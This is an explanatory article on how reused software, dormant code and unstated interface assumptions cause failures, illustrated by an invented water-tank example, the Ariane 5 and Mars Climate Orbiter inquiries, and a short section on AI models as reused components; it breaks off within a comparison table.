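# Reused code, dormant features and broken interface assumptions in automated systems

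## How software that worked can fail in a new setting

Software reuse means building a new system from existing code, written for an earlier product or in another organisation. Nearly all modern software depends on it. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009), in *Architectural Mismatch*, put the ratio at thousands of reused lines for every line a developer writes. A program can work well for years and then fail even though nobody has changed its code. The European launcher Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight in 1996 while using guidance code from the older Ariane 4, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost heavily when an old feature in its software started running again. Companies that build products on other people's AI models now face versions of the same problem.

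The operating context of a piece of software is the inputs, environment and neighbouring components it was built and tested for. Software is correct only relative to that context.

### A tank, a sensor and a 16-bit number

Take an invented case. A water company has a tank 20 metres high and a program that switches a pump off when the tank is full. A sensor reports the water level in millimetres, and a short function stores each reading:

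```
function store(reading):
    level = to_int16(reading)
    return level
```

A 16-bit signed integer is a whole number, positive or negative, stored in sixteen binary digits. Sixteen digits allow 65,536 patterns, which cover the range from −32,768 to 32,767. A full tank gives a reading of 20,000, so the programmer can prove that no reading will exceed the limit, and every test will confirm this.

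Now the company copies the program to a new water tower, 40 metres high. At 33 metres the reading is 33,000, which does not fit. Some languages raise an error, which stops the program unless the programmer wrote instructions for handling it. Others keep only the lowest sixteen binary digits, so a full tower, at 40,000, comes out as 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. The pump controller receives a level far below "full", so the pump keeps running. Whether the function is correct therefore depends on the height of the tank.

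Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares five accidents and concludes that safe use in another environment provides no information about safety in the present one. It adds that reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers made their decisions for a different system. The first claim seems too strong. Ten years of readings in the 20-metre tank are decent evidence about how the software handles levels up to 20 metres in any tank, but they are no evidence about 33 metres. A buyer who hears only "ten years without a fault" cannot tell whether that record covers the levels in the new tank.

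An interface is the agreed means by which one component passes data or requests to another. Parnas, in *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, a paper from the 1970s, wrote that the connections between modules, the separately built parts of a program, "are the assumptions which the modules make about each other". He called it a dangerous oversimplification to view an interface as little more than a list of function names and data types, which is often all that is written down. An interface assumption is anything about one component's data, units, limits or behaviour that must hold for another to work. The tank function relies on at least two assumptions that do not appear in its code, that readings come in millimetres and that none exceeds 32,767.

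A precondition is such an assumption in writing, a condition that must hold before anyone calls the function. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that every reusable module should carry its preconditions in the code itself. For the tank it takes one more line:

```
function store(reading):
    require -32768 <= reading <= 32767
    level = to_int16(reading)
    return level
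```

Developers can have the computer check the condition during testing and, if there is processing time to spare, in service. Jézéquel and Meyer put most weight on a third use, in which a reviewer goes through every call and asks whether it could break the condition. A reviewer who knew the height of the new tower would have stopped the copy. Meyer had a stake in the argument because his company promoted Eiffel, a language with such conditions built in, and the article refers readers to a critic who disagrees. The technique covers only the assumptions that someone thought to write down.

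### Reuse, reactivation and replacement

Three kinds of change can expose a hidden assumption while the code that rests on it stays the same.

Reuse moves software to a new operating context. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes how United Space Alliance, a spaceflight contractor, fitted spacecraft with GPS receivers that vendors had designed for aircraft. The company expected the receivers to need little adaptation or testing, but finding and fixing the software problems took far more time and money than planned. Some of the faults do not show in aviation, where a flight lasts minutes or hours, and appear only over the much longer flights of spacecraft. The documentation gave the equations but often not the reasons for them, and it left out the assumptions that held only near the Earth's surface. Leveson and Weiss also note that the software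 error behind the deaths from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had been harmless in the earlier Therac-20.

Reactivation means running dormant code in software that stays where it is. Dormant code can still be called in a running system, but it is no longer used or has never run. Suppose the tank program still contains a fine-measurement mode from when the company had a 3-metre tank. That mode records tenths of a millimetre, so a full tank used to give 30,000, which fits in sixteen binary digits. If an engineer turns the mode on today with the 20-metre tank full, the reading is 200,000. The program keeps only the lowest sixteen binary digits, which amount to 3,392, so the display shows a plausible 34 centimetres of water.

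Turning on dormant code often takes no programming, because a stored setting called a feature flag can turn a piece of functionality on or off.

```
if flag_is_on("fine_measurement"):
    store(reading_in_tenths)
else:
    store(reading_in_millimetres)
```

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags largely by how long they should stay in use. Release flags let a team ship unfinished work switched off, as "latent code which may never be turned on", and he says most should last a week or two. Experiment flags show different versions to different groups of users for the hours or weeks needed to get a statistical result. Operations flags let staff shut off a resource-intensive feature when traffic is heavy, and a few of these "kill switches" may stay almost indefinitely. Flags that reserve features for paying customers can last for years. A flag is stale when the team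 has settled the decision but left the switch and the unused branch in the code, where anyone who can edit the settings can turn that branch back on.

Software can fail when a component it works with is replaced. The maker of the water company's sensor discontinues it and ships a successor that reports tenths of a millimetre instead of millimetres. Every level above about 3.28 metres now overflows. Lower levels cause a less obvious error. When the water is 2 metres deep, the sensor sends 20,000, which the program reads as 20 metres, so it treats the tank as full and stops the pump. The precondition would have caught the overflow but not the false 20-metre reading, because 20,000 is a legal value.

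Parnas's rule for safe replacement is that engineers may change one module by itself only as long as they violate none of the assumptions that other modules make about it. He had some evidence that people can follow this rule. In 1971 fifteen students, working separately, wrote modules for a small indexing program to precise specifications. The modules could combine into 192 versions of the program, and all 25 that his testers tried ran. These figures exclude five more students whose modules did not meet the specifications. This was a classroom exercise, and Parnas remarked that any new method works well when enthusiastic researchers apply it to a small problem. When he moved on to operating systems, he found that hiding some details of the underlying machine made the system inefficient.

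Users of large systems come to depend on behaviour that nobody specified. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, gave an example in a comment on *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog post about another paper by Parnas. Hadoop's file-writing component happened to work safely when several threads of a program wrote at the same time, although the Java specification did not require it. HBase, a database that runs on top of Hadoop, depended on that property and broke when Hadoop released an encrypting version of the component that lacked it. The maintainers concluded that the accidental behaviour was now part of the interface, so they documented it and began repairing the new component. The developer wrote that they generally learn what other people's code relies on when users complain after a release.

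Software can also fail while it is being replaced. Operators of a large service usually install new software on a few machines at a time while the service keeps running, which is called a rolling upgrade. Until they finish, machines that work together run different versions, which is called version skew. Superuser's *Upgrades in OpenStack Nova remote procedure call APIs* explains that in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, newer code can then send messages that older services cannot interpret, or older code can leave out information that newer services need. This can happen even if each version works correctly by itself. Settings usually reach machines faster than new software does, and Industrial Empathy's *Version Skew* points out that a machine may receive a setting for a feature that its version does not yet have. Some projects publish limits on version skew. Kubernetes,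 which manages programs across clusters of machines, has a formal policy on how far apart the versions of its components may be.

### Models as reused parts

The AI models behind chatbots consist mainly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit its training data. A checkpoint is a saved set of trained parameters that others can load and reuse. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data for a narrower purpose. For example, a hospital might train a general language model further on discharge letters. The original model or component is called upstream, and a product or model built on it is called downstream. This kind of reuse has its own hazard, defect inheritance, in which a fault in the original model persists in the fine-tuned one.

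Many companies use models that run on a provider's computers. Their applications send text to the provider over a network and receive the model's output. The application must specify a model, either by a pinned version, which always refers to the same model, or by an alias, which the provider can point at a newer one. The provider can therefore replace the model behind an alias without the developers doing anything. A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date.

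A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Finding regressions in a model requires comparing the old and new versions on each input. An input that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong is called a negative flip. If the old model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 93, the new model may have gained ten correct answers and lost seven. A product that relied on those seven would get worse even though the average improved.

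Reactivating dormant code has only a loose counterpart in a trained model. A checkpoint contains no branch that an engineer could delete or switch on by name. The nearest thing is probably a behaviour that earlier training suppressed and that further training or an unusual input brings back. Preconditions differ more. A programmer can find the limit of 32,767 by reading the tank function, but nobody can read a model's limits off its parameters, so developers have to estimate them by testing, and the estimate is only as good as the choice of tests. The programs around a model are ordinary software. *Escaping Version Skew*, a talk by Ostrow, an engineer who works on reliability at OpenAI, covers breaking changes and partial rollouts, which are also problems in Kubernetes and OpenStack.

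### Why people reuse code, and why they leave it alone

Engineers reuse code partly to save money and time. Leveson and Weiss note that a complex control system can cost billions of dollars and take a decade to build, and that the technology is sometimes obsolete before the system is ready. Unlike new code, existing code also has a record of working, and most of the faults that ordinary use exposes have already appeared.

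Reusing code can save less than it appears to. Leveson and Weiss report that in a well-known experiment at NASA's Goddard centre, reuse ran at about 70% in the next project and then dwindled, until the centre could not recover the extra cost of making the modules reusable. People commission a new system because they want it to do something different, so its code has to differ too. In the 1990s, Garlan and colleagues had trouble even when they tried to assemble a system from parts intended for reuse. They were competent programmers, had the source code and used each part for its advertised purpose. The work took far longer than they expected, and the result was slow, huge and brittle. They traced virtually all of these problems to incompatible assumptions, built into the parts, about their operating environment.

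Engineers often leave working code alone as a precaution. Leveson calls that policy "well founded" because changes often introduce errors, particularly when the people who make them did not write the original. *My notes on the SRE book*, Ilmo's summary of Google's book on running large services, gives the company's estimate that roughly 70% of outages come from changes in a live system. The figure supports caution less than it seems to. Without a count of all changes, it gives no failure rate per change, and some of those outages may have struck components that nobody had touched, after a change to a neighboring component. Engineers who leave code alone cannot always keep its surroundings from changing.

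Keeping unneeded code is also risky. Leveson describes a filter for roll-rate data in the software of a Titan rocket's upper stage. The spacecraft's manufacturer had found that the mission did not need it, but the programme kept it for "consistency". In April 1999 an engineer's wrong entry for the filter's constant reduced the roll-rate data to zero, the vehicle lost control of its attitude, and a Milstar military satellite ended up in a useless orbit. Several layers of checking missed the error, which could not have happened if the filter had been removed. Leveson advises analysing the safety of reused software in its new system, stripping it to the functions the system needs, and rewriting it where the analysis would cost too much.

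### Kinds of evidence

Much of what people know about these failures comes from accident inquiries, which have access to documents, recorded data and staff. An inquiry can establish which input broke which assumption and which checks missed it. It cannot show how common such a failure is, because boards don't investigate reuse that went well. The choice of cause is also partly a matter of judgement. Leveson found that several boards implicated the software without looking in any depth at how people had developed it, and an analysis from the University of Bielefeld shows that experts have classified the Ariane 5 loss differently, as a specification fault or as a missing safeguard in the programming language. Companies' postmortems of their own outages come out faster and draw on internal logs, but the company decides what goes into them.

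Studies of code and bug records provide numbers that single cases cannot. Leveson cites an analysis by Lutz of 387 software errors from the testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and those the system needed, and from misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system. Such studies count only the faults that somebody noticed and recorded. Controlled experiments can provide better evidence of cause, because the researcher changes one thing, such as the checkpoint from which a model starts, and holds the rest fixed. However, a laboratory set-up differs from a working product. Researchers can also study live services by putting the same questions to a provider's model every month and seeing when the answers change, though they usually cannot tell why.

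Publication habits also skew the record. In *Why should reuse be hard?* (2009), a post on his blog Everybody's Libraries, Ockerbloom observed that most researchers prefer to write about success when describing their own work. Inquiries and postmortems skew the other way, because they are written only after something fails. Neither includes a count of the reuses that caused no incident, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

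## The Ariane 5 inquiry: guidance code reused outside its range

The first Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou, French Guiana, on the morning of 4 June 1996. It flew normally for about thirty seconds, then swerved, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, about $370 million, and a year's delay to the programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent Inquiry Board, whose inquiry took five weeks. Its chairman, Lions (1996), set out the findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*.

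The Board considered its technical chain of events proven beyond reasonable doubt. Telemetry reached the ground until 42 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and searchers recovered both guidance units, whose memories held a record of how each had stopped. Engineers then reproduced the failure by running the guidance software with the trajectory of the lost flight. The Board knew less about the reasons for people's decisions, for which it relied on documents and on what the project teams told it.

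### From one number to a break-up

An inertial reference unit uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate a launcher's orientation and velocity. On Ariane 5 it sent these figures to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The launcher carried two units with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The units' design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

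Before launch, each unit has to align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The function that does this assumes the launcher is standing still in a known place. It also calculates a value called the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. Once the launcher leaves the ground, the function treats real movement as sensor error and its results are meaningless, but on Ariane 5 it kept running after lift-off.

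The software stored the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, the format in the water-tank example. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About thirty seconds into the flight, the value became too large for the integer, and the processor raised an exception, an error signal that interrupts a program. The programmers had written no instructions for handling it at that point in the code, so the unit followed a general rule and reported a failure, saved a record of its state and shut down its processor.

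The standby unit stopped first, and the active one followed about a twentieth of a second later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data, commanding a large correction for a deviation that had not happened. The nozzles of both boosters swung to their limit, followed by the main engine's. The launcher turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the boosters tore away. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

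| Seconds from ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Guidance units enter flight mode, and the alignment function's last 50 seconds begin |
| about +7 | Lift-off |
| +36.7 | Standby unit shuts down |
| about +36.75 | Active unit shuts down |
| about +39 | Launcher breaks up |
| +47 | Alignment function would have stopped |

If the bias had taken about ten seconds longer to reach the limit, the function would have stopped first.

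### Why the alignment function was still running

The 50 seconds came from a requirement for earlier Ariane models that was more than ten years old by 1996. On Ariane 4, the guidance units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and five seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. Controllers wanted to be able to restart the countdown quickly if they halted it between those two points, because a fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. The designers therefore kept the alignment running for the first 50 seconds of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Launch teams used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

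Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that this reflected the usual reluctance to change software that worked well. The function still ran on every flight, so it was not dormant code.

The Board also questioned the original Ariane 4 design. Even if a launcher must allow for a late hold in the countdown, it does not need alignment after it leaves the pad, so the designers could have stopped the function at lift-off.

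### Why the conversion had no protection

Checking a value before converting it takes processor time, and the project had set a target of at most 80% load for the unit's computer. Engineers examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together. The source code contained no reference to a justification for it, and outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption among the project's extensive documentation.

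Jézéquel and Meyer defend the omission on the ground that engineers need not check for a condition they have proved impossible. They argue that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 and became wrong only with the new trajectory. On an Ariane 4 trajectory the bias indeed cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the bias might take after lift-off. The engineers seem to have relied on a judgement that happened to hold on Ariane 4 rather than on a proof.

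### What the tests left out

The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements and specification. Test engineers check equipment against its specification, so they tested the unit under environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to impose but never took it through an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. They could have done this on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable to imitate the launcher's rotation and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

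The other main opportunity was at the lead contractor's simulation facility. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations, in which the computer's steering commands change the simulated launcher's motion and that motion in turn changes the sensor data. They used much of the real equipment but replaced both guidance units with specially written software. The original plan had included the real units, and the project dropped them in 1992 for several reasons:

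- The units would already have passed their own qualification as equipment.
- The electronics that generated the test signals could not match the precision that the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate failures of a unit only with a model of it.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the facility in steps of six, which complicated the connection and could reduce precision further.

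The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to check the whole system. The argument based on earlier qualification was the weakest, because those tests had never included the new trajectory. The reviews, which involved all the major partners, did not reveal the gap either.

### Two identical units

A spare protects against failures that strike the units independently. If each unit independently broke down on one flight in a thousand, to use an invented figure, both would fail on one flight in a million. Identical units share any design fault, so the failures it causes are not independent. Both units on Ariane 5 sensed the same motion and ran the same software, so the same value stopped both. Le Lann points out that adding more identical units does not help against such a fault. Designers must either prove that the design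 is free of such faults or use units that differ from one another.

The rule to shut down the processor made sense for hardware failures, where a component in one unit breaks and the system can switch to the healthy unit. The Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* quotes an investigator who analysed the source and machine code. He says the overflow did not cause the loss by itself, because later logic in the software treated it as a hardware error.

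The units could not restart in flight because recalculating the orientation after a shutdown is too difficult. The Board thought the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates. Nothing had broken in either unit, and the failed calculation served no purpose in flight, so those estimates would presumably have been good.

Le Lann also faults the main computer for accepting diagnostic data as flight data, and suggests that it should have compared the units' outputs and followed the majority. Voting works when most of the units are right, but two units that fail in the same way leave no correct value to choose. Le Lann concedes that more units would not have saved this flight.

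### What the Board recommended

The Board made fourteen recommendations. It wanted alignment switched off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, no function running in flight unless it was needed. It said sensors should never stop sending the best data they have. It also recommended running a complete closed-loop simulation before every mission, with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

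The Board recommended that reviewers identify every hidden assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives, and check the range of every variable. They should give the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code. People from outside the project should take part in the reviews and judge the substance of the arguments, rather than confirm that someone had carried out the checks. The Board also rejected the programme's view that software is correct until someone shows a fault, and preferred to assume that it is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

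In the 1996 ESA press release *Ariane 501*, the agencies promised to switch off or inhibit alignment after lift-off, remove the processor shutdown and test the guidance electronics with simulations of real trajectories. BTW Media reports that they accepted all fourteen recommendations, turned them into more than forty actions and completed the launcher's qualification flights in 1998, but that public records do not show how consistently the reforms were kept up. Le Lann notes in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that alignment was off after lift-off on the next two flights. Neither flight therefore tested a repair to the conversion.

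### The dispute over contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer called the loss a "reuse specification error". The limit on the horizontal bias, they wrote, appeared in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code. They proposed a precondition, which begins roughly like this in their language, Eiffel:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
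```

They argued that any competent quality team would have checked each call against this line and seen that Ariane 5 violated it. They concluded that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash.

Garlington (1997), a flight-control software developer at Lockheed Martin, used the Board's report to dispute this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He first pointed out errors in the precondition itself. It accepts an integer, but the real variable was a floating-point number, so the fatal conversion would have happened before the check. It also has no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass and then overflow.

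The value of *Maximum_bias* is not obvious either, because programmers often scale a quantity to fill the available integers. Garlington gives an example in which values from −25 to 25 fill the 16-bit range. On that scale, a maximum of 20 for Ariane 4 becomes 26,214, which fits, but 30 would become about 39,300, which is too large. A programmer who set *Maximum_bias* to 32,767 and checked the unscaled value against it would accept 30, which would overflow after scaling.

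These errors are easy to correct. Garlington's other objections, about what people on the project would have done, are stronger. The engineers believed that the bias had a wide safety margin, so they might not have written the precondition. If they had, a reviewer would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to see the violation, and the partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the specification. Checks during testing would have found nothing, because no test used that trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer expected the checks to be off in flight, to save processor time. If the checks had been on, a violated precondition would have raised an exception, and the specification required a shutdown after any exception. Jézéquel and Meyer overlook this requirement when they describe the exception as an uncaught error that crashed the software in the usual way.

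In an exchange with Meyer, David Gillon also wrote that the project had reused the whole guidance unit rather than a software module (Meyer and Gillon, 2000). This weakens the claim about checking calls. Jézéquel and Meyer imagine Ariane 5 software calling an Ariane 4 routine with an illegal value, but by the Board's account, the conversion was part of the alignment software, which also came from Ariane 4. A reviewer who compared the two pieces of code would have found them consistent, because what had changed was the launcher's motion.

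Jézéquel answered Garlington on a web page that also collects other people's comments. He wrote that contracts are strictly neither sufficient nor necessary, and that the important step is checking a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language the guidance software was written in, agreed on the need for clear interfaces. But he found the claim for Eiffel unconvincing, saying that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash.

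The Board's findings support Jézéquel's more modest claim. The unit's specification did not state the operating restrictions that followed from its design, and the Board thought such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The Board wrote that it would have served to identify the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Such a statement amounts to a precondition for the whole unit, written for the engineers who choose and install it, who are more likely to know the trajectory than a programmer at the supplier.

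Garlington preferred an integrated system test. This remedy has better evidence than contracts, because simulations after the accident reproduced the failure with the code unchanged. It is still uncertain whether the project would have run such a test with the right trajectory, which depended on management as much as technique.

### The case for systems engineering

Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, disagreed with the Board's conclusion that errors in the software's specification and design had caused the loss. He argued that programmers cannot guess the possible range of horizontal velocity, because it depends on physics and on the launcher. The flight would have failed in the same way, he said, if the supplier had built the conversion as an electronic circuit with the same 16-bit limit. He therefore put the fault in systems engineering, the work of turning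 a project's needs into complete specifications for each part. His 1996 analysis lists ten such faults. The later article describes the software as suited to a fictitious "Ariane 4.5" and traces the ten faults to one, the failure to specify that Ariane 5 needed no alignment after lift-off.

The Board's findings largely support his account of where the knowledge was missing. The supplier followed the specification it received, and the decisions to keep the alignment function and omit the trajectory were made above the level of the code. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a page from the University of Bielefeld group, also finds his argument compelling. But he is unfair to the Board, whose recommendations include trajectory data in specifications, whole-system tests and clearer responsibilities among the partners. He writes that it ignored the weakness of identical spares, although the Board had warned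 that losing a software function was hazardous because both units ran the same software.

His claim of a single cause depends on counting only the earliest fault in the chain. Even with alignment still running, either a protected conversion or a rule that kept the processors working would have saved the flight.

Like Meyer, Le Lann had an interest in the outcome. His research group had developed a method that requires engineers to prove a system's design correct before anyone builds it. He lists its uses in avionics, aircraft landing systems and nuclear safety, but does not compare them with projects that did not use it. The method would have required someone to ask the launcher's engineers for the range of horizontal velocity on Ariane 5. That question would probably have exposed the fault, if the partners who had agreed to omit the trajectory were willing to answer it.

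## The Mars Climate Orbiter inquiry: a conversion factor lost in reused code

Three years after the Ariane 5 loss, NASA lost a spacecraft because of numbers that fitted their format but were in the wrong unit. Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals for Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the orbiter and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never resumed contact. Six days later, engineers found that a file on the ground gave impulses in pound-force seconds and that JPL's software had read them as newton-seconds.

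NASA appointed a board in mid-October, which published its findings on 10 November in the *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). The Board worked quickly because Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December. Its first task was to find anything in the orbiter's loss that might also endanger the lander.

### How a small error grew

The orbiter controlled its orientation with motor-driven flywheels called reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. Sunlight exerts a very slight pressure, which twisted the orbiter because its solar array was not symmetrical about its body. The wheels had to spin faster and faster to hold the orbiter steady. Before they reached their limit, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down, and each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path.

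JPL's navigators had to allow for these pushes. After each firing, the orbiter sent data to the ground, where a program called SM_FORCES, for "small forces", calculated the impulse and wrote it to a file. Impulse is force multiplied by the time it acts, and dividing it by the spacecraft's mass gives the change in velocity. The interface specification, which set the file's format and units, required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so JPL's software underestimated every push by that factor.

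Suppose, for illustration, that one firing delivers 1 pound-force second, which is 4.45 newton-seconds. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch, so its velocity changes by 4.45 ÷ 629, or about 7.1 millimetres per second. The file contains the number 1, which the navigation software interprets as 1 newton-second, so it calculates a change of 1 ÷ 629, or about 1.6 millimetres per second. The difference of 5.5 millimetres per second persists after the firing. If nothing else acts on the spacecraft for 100 days, it ends up about 47 kilometres from its calculated position. On the real flight, gravity, course corrections and tracking data also affected the error.

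The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter 180 degrees every day to cancel out the twist from sunlight. Later studies found this "barbecue" mode unnecessary, and the project dropped it without telling the navigators. SpaceDaily reports that there were hundreds of firings and that the errors added up gradually and were difficult to detect.

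The Board's summary describes errors accumulating throughout the nine-month journey, but its detailed account suggests a shorter period. For the first four months the file had so many formatting errors that the navigators could not use it. They made their own estimates from e-mails in which Lockheed Martin told them when a firing was taking place. The wrong units therefore probably did not enter the calculations until April 1999, unless the navigators reprocessed the earlier firings.

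Tracking from Earth could not easily reveal the error. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed by the Doppler shift, a change in the frequency of its radio signal that shows only movement towards or away from the Earth. Most of the thrust acted at right angles to both that line and the flight path, and the unmodelled part of the thrust carried the orbiter closer to Mars.

| Closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
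|---|---|
| Target of the fourth course correction, calculated on 8 September | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates in the week after the correction on 15 September | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the project considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The Board concluded that the orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or flew out the other side into an orbit around the Sun.

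### Three accounts of the missing factor

The Board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in SM_FORCES. It wrote that the specification requiring them "was not followed". It recommended that Lockheed Martin train its programmers more in using such specifications, and found that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end. The Board did not explain how the pound-force figures got into the program.

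Leveson compares this account with two others. According to her, the space journalist James Oberg claimed in *Why the Mars Probe Went Off Course* (1999) that JPL had never specified the units. His later article in The Space Review, *The dark side of space disaster theories*, makes a weaker claim, that the table of thruster effects was in the wrong units and "not labeled so explicitly". That could be true even if a separate document did specify newton-seconds. However, the article's figures are unreliable. It says the error was a factor of about three and the orbiter was "a few hundred kilometers" too low, both of which conflict with the Board's reconstruction.

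The third version comes from the developers. In a 2001 conference paper that Leveson quotes, Euler, Jolly and Curtis wrote that the orbiter's program started from software for Mars Global Surveyor, a spacecraft already orbiting Mars. The orbiter had thrusters of a different size from the same vendor, so the programmers had to replace the thruster equation. The vendor supplied its equations in pound-force units. The Global Surveyor team had correctly included the factor of 4.45, but it was inside the equation with no clear comment. The orbiter's team did not recognise it and left it out of the new equation.

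An invented pair of lines shows how easily this can happen. Say the old thruster produced 2 pounds of force and the new one produces 5:

```
impulse = 8.9 * seconds     # old thruster
impulse = 5 * seconds       # new thruster
```

The 8.9 is 2 × 4.45, but a reader can't tell that from the line. A reviewer would expect the two constants to differ because the thrusters are different. The correct new constant is 22.25.

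The acceptance test also missed the mistake, because testers compared the program's output with hand-calculated reference values that left out the same factor. Agreement between two results is evidence only if they could have gone wrong independently. For the same reason, the identical spare on Ariane 5 gave no protection.

The developers' account of how the factor disappeared seems the most credible. It explains a detail that the Board left open and is consistent with the Board's finding that a metric specification existed. Euler, who co-wrote it, was hardly neutral. The Los Angeles Times (1999) identifies him as director of Lockheed Martin's Mars programme and reports that the Mars losses were likely to cost the company any remaining profit on the contract. But he and his co-authors conceded that the specification required metric units, although they would have gained from saying that JPL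 had never specified the units. This concession counts against Oberg's original claim. Soon after the loss, Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice president, told the same newspaper that the normal thing was to use metric units "and to specify that" (*Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, 1999). His remark leaves open whether anyone had done so for this file.

The guidance code on Ariane 5 failed because engineers reused it from a different launcher without changing it. On Mars Climate Orbiter, the programmers did adapt the reused code to the new spacecraft, but in doing so they removed a conversion they did not know was there. A comment beside the old constant would probably have helped, as would a test that compared the output with the specification instead of with another calculation.

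### Warnings that the project did not act on

People on the project noticed signs of the error for more than five months:

- In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the corrected files, the navigators could see that the data underestimated the effect of the firings.
- Through the spring and summer, the measured Doppler shift around the firings did not match the predictions. The navigators reported this only informally and relied on e-mail instead of JPL's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.
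- As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways, from Doppler data, from distance data and from both. The calculations from Doppler data alone consistently put the path closer to the planet, and nobody resolved the difference.
- In the last week, the estimated altitude fell from the 226 kilometres planned to 150–170, and then to 110.

Shortly before the engine burn, the team discussed a fifth course correction that could have raised the orbiter's path, but did not carry it out. Nobody had prepared the procedure or set criteria for using it, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time to send the commands and check the result. A change of orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for Polar Lander. Oberg, in The Space Review, blames managers who would not respond to the navigators' concerns until they could "prove the probe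 was off course".

None of the estimates was below 80 kilometres, so the figures never showed that the orbiter would be lost. But each estimate was lower than the one before, and an error that consistently pushes estimates in one direction is more worrying than random scatter. Someone with time to look at the series might have noticed this. In the period before arrival, however, two people handled the orbiter's navigation, in a group running three missions at once.

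Correct figures were available throughout, because the orbiter's own computer calculated the velocity changes in metric units and sent them to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch. The Board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. It suggested that the navigators had learned too little about the orbiter partly because they assumed it was much like Global Surveyor. According to the developers, the software's technical management likewise accepted the argument that the program was "just like" Global Surveyor's and did not look at the details.

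A second report by the same Board, NASA (2000), added money and staff to the explanation. The Mars programme had agreed to significant cuts compared with earlier projects without making its checks more disciplined to compensate. JPL's director, Edward Stone, had similarly emphasised "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

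### Leveson's comparison of five losses

Leveson examined the orbiter alongside four other spacecraft losses to see whether they had causes in common.

| Loss | Part played by software | Unneeded function or operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Both guidance units shut down after a number overflowed | Alignment after lift-off |
| SOHO, a solar observatory, 1998 (contact restored after four months) | Revised ground commands omitted one that switched an automatic function back on | A new function where an existing one would have served |
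| Titan IV/Centaur with a Milstar satellite, 1999 | A wrong constant reduced the roll-rate data to zero | The roll-rate filter |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | The ground software wrote impulses in the wrong unit | Official report gives no information |
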